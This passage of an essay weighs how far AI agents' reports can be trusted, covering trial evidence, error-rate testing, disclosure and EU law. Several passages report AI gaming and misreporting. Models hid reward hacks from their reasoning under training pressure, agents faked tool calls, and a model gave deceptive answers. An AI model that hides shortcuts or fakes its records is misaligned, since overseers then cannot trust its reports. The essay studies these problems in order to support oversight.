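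The jury should treat even that ratio of 40 with caution. If the chatbot's real rate of false matches were 8 percent, the ratio would be 10, but the chatbot would still make at most one false match in 50 trials about one time in twelve. The other 49 or 50 men should also look something like Reed, as the other people in a police line-up should resemble the suspect.

The defence may not get the access it needs to run these tests. The company may have replaced the version that the officer used, or its terms may forbid outside testing. The officer may not have kept the prompt, just as police departments did not keep the first drafts of AI-written reports. The committee's draft note tells judges to consider what records a system keeps, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether the other side and independent evaluators have access, for instance through research licences. This guidance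 is useful, but it does not give the defence a right to run the tests. A defendant with a public defender would also need money to hire someone to run them.

The note suggests other ways to challenge AI evidence in front of the jury. The opponent can present reports, data or a rival expert, or point to occasions when the system contradicted itself. The committee borrowed this last method from Rule 806, which lets a party attack the credibility of an absent speaker whose hearsay the judge has admitted, although the committee had rejected hearsay as the basis for its own rule. It also recommends telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it, but such a general warning won't help them judge Reed's case.

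In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, LCJ, a group of corporate and defence lawyers, asked the committee to discuss whether AI evidence can be properly tested at trial without an expert to cross-examine. Under the version that members preferred, the expert might persuade the judge before the trial, possibly in writing, and never appear at the trial itself. The jury would hear about Reed only from the officer. The version that required an expert at trial would cost more, but it would let the defence ask the expert how often the chatbot picks the wrong man and what happened when testers changed the prompt.

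## How much evidence and disclosure would justify trust

Suppose an agent reports that none of a project's forty files contains a password, and a programmer has to decide whether to publish the project today. If the report is true, publishing now instead of next week is worth €100 to her. If it is false, a stranger will find the password and she will lose €9,900.

Let *p* be the probability that the report is true, *G* her gain if it is true and *L* her loss if it is false, both compared with waiting. On average, publishing brings her *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is more than zero when

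*p* > *L* ÷ (*L* + *G*)

Her loss would be 99 times her gain, so the threshold is 9,900 ÷ 10,000, or 99 percent. For the traveller choosing between two hotel doors, the gain and the loss are about equal, so a probability above about 50 percent is enough. *L* has to include other people's losses too, because a radiologist who accepts a false all-clear loses much less than her patient does.

A cheap check raises the threshold. If a colleague can reliably search the files for €20, the programmer saves €20 by skipping the search but accepts an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × €9,900. She should skip it only if the chance that the report is false is below 20 ÷ 9,900, or about 0.2 percent.

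### Whether high stakes change what people may believe

Philosophers disagree about whether the stakes affect only what the programmer should do, or also what she knows and is justified in believing. The second view is called pragmatic encroachment. The argument for it starts from three plausible claims. You can know something even if there is a small chance it is false. If you know something, you may rely on it in deciding what to do. And what you stand to lose makes no difference to whether you know it.

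Suppose the AI's report that there is no password is true, and the evidence makes it 97 percent likely. The programmer needs a higher probability than that before she may publish. Her colleague has the same evidence but only wants to tidy a private folder. If 97 percent is ever enough for knowledge, he knows there is no password. If people with the same evidence know the same things whatever the stakes, the programmer knows it too, and if people may act on what they know, she may publish. But 97 percent is below her threshold, so at least one of these three claims must be false. Fantl and McGrath reject the claim that the stakes make no difference to knowledge, so on their view the colleague knows there is no password and the programmer doesn't.

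Fantl and McGrath distinguish two versions of their view. In 2002 they argued that whatever you know is "practically adequate", meaning that the gap between your evidence and certainty makes no difference to what you should do. Jason Stanley emphasised a different thesis in 2005, that knowledge depends on the stakes. Fantl and McGrath's *Pragmatic encroachment* extends the argument from knowledge to anything warranted enough to be a reason for believing something else. On that view, the programmer can't even use "there is no password" as a premise for concluding that the project is harmless.

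Critics can reply that the programmer does know, but that the stakes defeat her reason for acting on what she knows. McGrath, in *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?*, finds this reply initially attractive but rejects it. But pragmatic encroachment also implies, oddly, that the programmer could come to know what is in the files by deciding not to publish them. Its defenders also have to decide which stakes count. Baumann (2024), in *What's A(t) Stake?*, distinguishes event-stakes, knowledge-stakes and action-stakes.

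For AI reports it is simpler to keep belief and action separate. Tests measure how often an agent's reports are true, and that figure is the same whatever the reader plans to do. Both sides agree that the programmer shouldn't publish at 97 percent. Problems arise when people pass reports on. If the colleague tells her flatly that there is no password, she receives a conclusion that met his threshold but not hers. He should tell her how likely it is that there is no password. For the same reason, a company whose system serves readers with very different stakes should publish an error rate.

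### From a threshold to a test

A tester can check an agent's reports by running trials, which are jobs for which the tester already knows the right answer. If the agent's reports are false at a rate *e*, the probability that *n* independent trials contain no false report is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 percent, 300 trials would all succeed slightly less than 5 percent of the time. So if 300 trials produce no false report, either the error rate is below 1 percent or the tester has been unusually lucky. In general, *n* trials without a false report put the error rate below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence.

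| Loss as a multiple of the gain | Probability needed | Highest error rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 10% | 30 | 47 |
| 99 | 99% | 1% | 300 | 474 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,740 |

The number of trials required soon becomes impractical. If being hit by a car is a million times worse than waiting for the next green light, an app would need about three million clean trials before a blind pedestrian could rely on it alone. Adding a second source is much easier. Suppose the app and her own hearing are each wrong one time in a hundred, for unrelated reasons, and the light is as likely to be red as green. When both indicate green, they are wrong about once in 9,800 times, which is much better than either alone but still far short of one in a million.

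The 3/*n* rule is cautious. It requires 300 clean trials to set an upper limit of 1 percent on the error rate. Someone who began by thinking every error rate equally likely would expect a rate of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* clean trials, which is 1 percent after 98 trials and 0.33 percent after 300. The extra trials provide a margin of safety, which is useful because real tests seldom meet the rule's conditions exactly.

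Other evidence can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose 90 percent of similar projects contain no password. The odds that a project is clean are 9 to 1 before the report and have to reach 99 to 1 after it, so the report must have a likelihood ratio of 11. If the agent always reports "none" when a project is clean, the ratio is at least 11 as long as the agent misses no more than one password in eleven. A tester could establish that by hiding 33 passwords in test projects and confirming that the agent finds them all.

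### What breaks the inference

The test cases have to resemble the jobs people give the agent. Suppose it makes false reports on 0.2 percent of jobs with short files and 20 percent of jobs with long ones. A tester who uses only short files has a better than even chance of seeing no false reports in 300 trials. If one real job in ten involves long files, the agent's actual error rate is about 2.2 percent, more than twice the ceiling the test seemed to establish.

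Customers need to count errors again for each new model version. GPT-5.1 gave deceptive answers about missing charts much more often than GPT-5, so a good record with the older model would have misled anyone who switched. A customer who can't run 300 trials after every update can still run 30, which would reveal a large change. If all 30 are without errors, the error rate is probably below 10 percent.

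Trials also count for less when their errors are correlated. Suppose a tester asks ten questions about each of 30 files, and an agent that misreads a file tends to get several questions about that file wrong. If the correlation between errors on the same file is 0.5, the 300 trials are worth about 55 independent ones (300 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.5, a standard formula from survey statistics), and the ceiling rises from 1 percent to about 5.5 percent.

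Selective publication has a similar effect. If twenty companies each run 300 trials on systems with a true error rate of 1 percent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one gets a perfect score, and that company is the most likely to advertise its result.

The hardest problem is choosing the reference class, the group of past reports to compare the present one with. The agent's report about passwords could be compared with all its reports, with its reports on projects of this size, or with its reports that something is absent. These groups can have very different error rates. In the diary study of blind users, for example, the app's answers about text contained errors much more often than its answers overall.

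A narrower group of trials is usually a better guide, but it provides less evidence. If 12 of 300 clean trials resemble the programmer's project, those 12 show only that the error rate for projects like hers is probably below 22 percent. There is no formula for choosing the right group, but testers can vary the features known to cause errors, such as file length, image quality or leading questions, and publish the results separately so that readers can find the figure closest to their own case.

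### A certificate based on repeated questions

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a "reliance certificate" for cases where nobody has tested a system on anything similar, or where there is no agreed right answer to test it against. The certificate grades a single recommendation by putting variations of the question to the model and checking whether the recommendation reverses. Their version covers choices between two options, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students.

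| Tier | What changes | Example | Grade if the answer reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing; the model answers the same question ten more times | Laptop or tablet for college students? | No Warrant |
| T1 | The wording, but not the decision | Tablet or laptop? Which is *worse*? | No Warrant |
| T2 | The situation becomes narrower | Engineering students | Conditional Warrant |
| T3 | The situation becomes broader or shifts to a related one | High-school students | Basic Warrant |

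A recommendation that passes all four tiers receives Strong Warrant. One reversal is enough to fail a tier, and success at a later tier can't make up for it. The grades also help people decide what to do next. If the recommendation "laptop" receives Conditional Warrant, the person considering it should find out what the student is studying, because the answer depends on it.

Vardi and Sedoc tried the certificate on seven models with 100 questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol received No Warrant on 25 and Meta's small Llama 3.1 model on 81. The models' stated confidence was a poor substitute for the test. Two models reported 100 percent confidence when asked whether a musician does better to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but both changed their answers when the question was repeated or reworded.

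The grades do carry some information. In a separate set of 40 questions, experts decided in advance which grade each recommendation deserved and, for 30 of them, which option was better. Whenever a model's certificate for one of those 30 was above No Warrant, the model had chosen the experts' option. But the certificates' grades exactly matched the experts' grades on only 30 to 60 percent of questions, depending on the model. People also tended to agree with each other more on questions where the models' answers received higher grades.

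But a few repetitions can't establish much stability. Ten identical answers are compatible with a reversal rate of up to about 26 percent, by the calculation behind the 3/*n* rule. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a certificate covers only a limited number of variations, so the grade may be too high but not too low. They also warn that a "stubborn" model could earn Strong Warrant for everything. They add that the grade shouldn't decide by itself whether to act, because a mistake may be minor in one case and irreversible in another.

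Stubbornness is a bigger problem for observation reports, which Vardi and Sedoc didn't test. An X-ray system that reports a fracture for every patient would give the same answer however often a doctor repeated or reworded the question. It would pass every tier even though its reports have a likelihood ratio of 1. To show that a system has observed something, we need to ask it the same question while the facts change, but the certificate changes only the question. Reynolds makes a related prediction, that checking a model's answers against each other should help most when they lack coherence. A model that never received the X-ray is missing information that rewording the question doesn't supply.

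A certificate for observation reports would therefore need another tier, in which testers remove or swap the input and check that the answer changes. Even without this tier, the test is useful for finding bad reports. If an app reads a label as "200 mg" and then reads the same photograph as "20 mg", the user has good reason to believe neither reading.

### What a report should disclose

The programmer can't tell from "none of them contains a password" whether the report meets her 99 percent threshold. She could make a fair estimate if the report came with five short entries.

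| Disclosure | Possible entry for the password search | Who should supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Which input arrived | 40 files, none cut short | The program that passes files to the agent |
| What the agent examined | 31 files in full; 9 never opened, with their names | The same program, from its log |
| Which steps are logged outside the model's control | All file requests; the agent cannot edit the log | The company that runs the agent |
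| The tested error rate for this task | Missed 2 of 400 hidden passwords in files it had opened; this version, last month | Whoever ran the tests |
| Who answers for mistakes | A named company, with a contact and the limits of its liability | That company |

Suppose 10 percent of such projects contain a password, which is equally likely to be in any of the forty files, and the agent reports "none" whenever it finds nothing. If it had read every file and missed 0.5 percent of passwords, as in the tests, the chance of a remaining password would be about 0.06 percent. The nine unopened files raise that chance to 2.5 percent, which is too high for her to publish. But the second entry lists the nine files she needs to search. If she searches them carefully and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.04 percent and she can publish.

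A system's tested error rate helps a user only if she knows how many trials it came from and what kind they were. A figure of 99 percent accuracy could come from 100 trials or 10,000, on short files or long ones. The tester should also give separate error rates for reports that something is present and reports that it is absent, because a detector's all-clears can be very reliable while most of its alarms are false.

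The log has to be outside the agent's control because agents have faked tool calls in their transcripts. Naming who answers for mistakes provides the assurance that a model can't give, although it doesn't make this particular report more likely to be true. A company that has to pay for errors also has a reason to find out how often they happen.

The amount of disclosure should depend on the stakes. The traveller in the hotel corridor needs none of this.

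### Notices that people ignore

A table under every answer would soon become a nuisance, particularly for a blind user who has to listen to it. People probably wouldn't use it either, since participants in Kim's experiment trusted a poor search engine too much even when its answers contained hedges.

Software can act on some of the entries so that the user doesn't have to. If no image arrived, the application can withhold the description instead of adding a warning to it. If the agent left files unopened, the coding tool can prompt the programmer to choose whether to continue before it displays the report. The other entries are mainly for people who choose and supervise systems. A hospital's buyer, for instance, can study the error rates once on behalf of hundreds of doctors.

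A more troubling objection is that disclosure lets companies shift the blame. A company that writes "check all important information" can later tell an injured user that she was warned. Naming who answers for mistakes is meant to prevent this, but a company could name the user. That is fair only if she can check the information with reasonable effort. A programmer who receives the names of nine unopened files can search them, so it seems fair to hold her responsible if she doesn't. A blind user who hears "check the dose on the label" can't do so by herself, and the warning shouldn't relieve the company of responsibility for a wrong dose.

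### Disclosures that training can remove

A model's disclosure of what it skipped would be useful, but training may discourage it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for problems such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. If a developer penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to stop mentioning the shortcut.

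Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case of this (quoted in Cheng 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training put pressure directly on the written reasoning. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent, but features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common, and the share of hacks that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who counted only the words would have wrongly concluded that the model was cheating much less. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start.

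The change made the model's silence about hacks much weaker evidence that it had worked honestly. If the model never reports a hack that didn't happen, silence was at first about nine times as likely after honest work as after a hack (1 ÷ 0.112). By the end, it was less than three times as likely (1 ÷ 0.364).

This was one small run, and it concerned the reasoning rather than the final report to a user. But final reports are under similar pressure, since people prefer answers without hedges and developers train models on those preferences. Reading the reasoning may not expose a false report. According to *Why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, models that misrepresent their work often show no plan to deceive in their reasoning, where a typical passage is "Let me summarize what I've done."

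Developers should avoid penalising models for admitting omissions, and users should welcome these admissions, but neither should rely on them for facts that ordinary software can record. Training can change whether a model mentions that it left nine files unopened. A separate program can list those files from its own log, and training the model won't affect that list as long as the model can't alter the program.

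### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out its four duties. Providers of chatbots and similar systems must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way. Organisations that use AI must tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, and must label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the industry federation FEDIL.

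According to the guidelines, the first duty is meant to help people avoid overreliance and adjust their trust. A notice that the source is AI does little to help with this, because it appears beside true and false reports alike. At most, it prompts a reader to ask for the information she needs.

The guidelines go a little further for agents. An agent should disclose on whose behalf it is acting, which partly establishes who is responsible. It should also identify itself as AI to the person instructing it at key steps such as reporting and validation, including when it relies on the output of other AI systems. That last disclosure could help a programmer whose agent had collected summaries from helpers, although the agent wouldn't have to list the files that nobody opened. The guidelines aren't binding. The European Commission (2026) approved their content in July but left formal adoption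 until all the translations were ready.

They also exempt some decision-support systems from the first duty, if the user sees only the output and can't interact with the system. A detector that only marks suspicious spots on a mammogram seems to fit that description.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems come closer to what a reader needs. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires instructions that identify the provider and give the system's intended purpose, limitations and level of accuracy, including the metrics used. Article 12 requires such systems to be able to log events automatically. But the instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, so a patient might never see them. A single accuracy figure also may not apply to her case. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act covers so many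 techniques and uses that it is hard to write criteria that are both general and useful.

These rules don't apply yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and biometrics, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law regulates. The postponement also covers AI used in law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). California's police departments already have to keep an AI's first draft and a record of the footage it was based on.

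An ordinary coding agent or photo-description app will usually not count as high-risk even then. Its users will be told that they are dealing with AI, but beyond that they will have only what the company chooses to publish or what a large customer requires it to disclose by contract.
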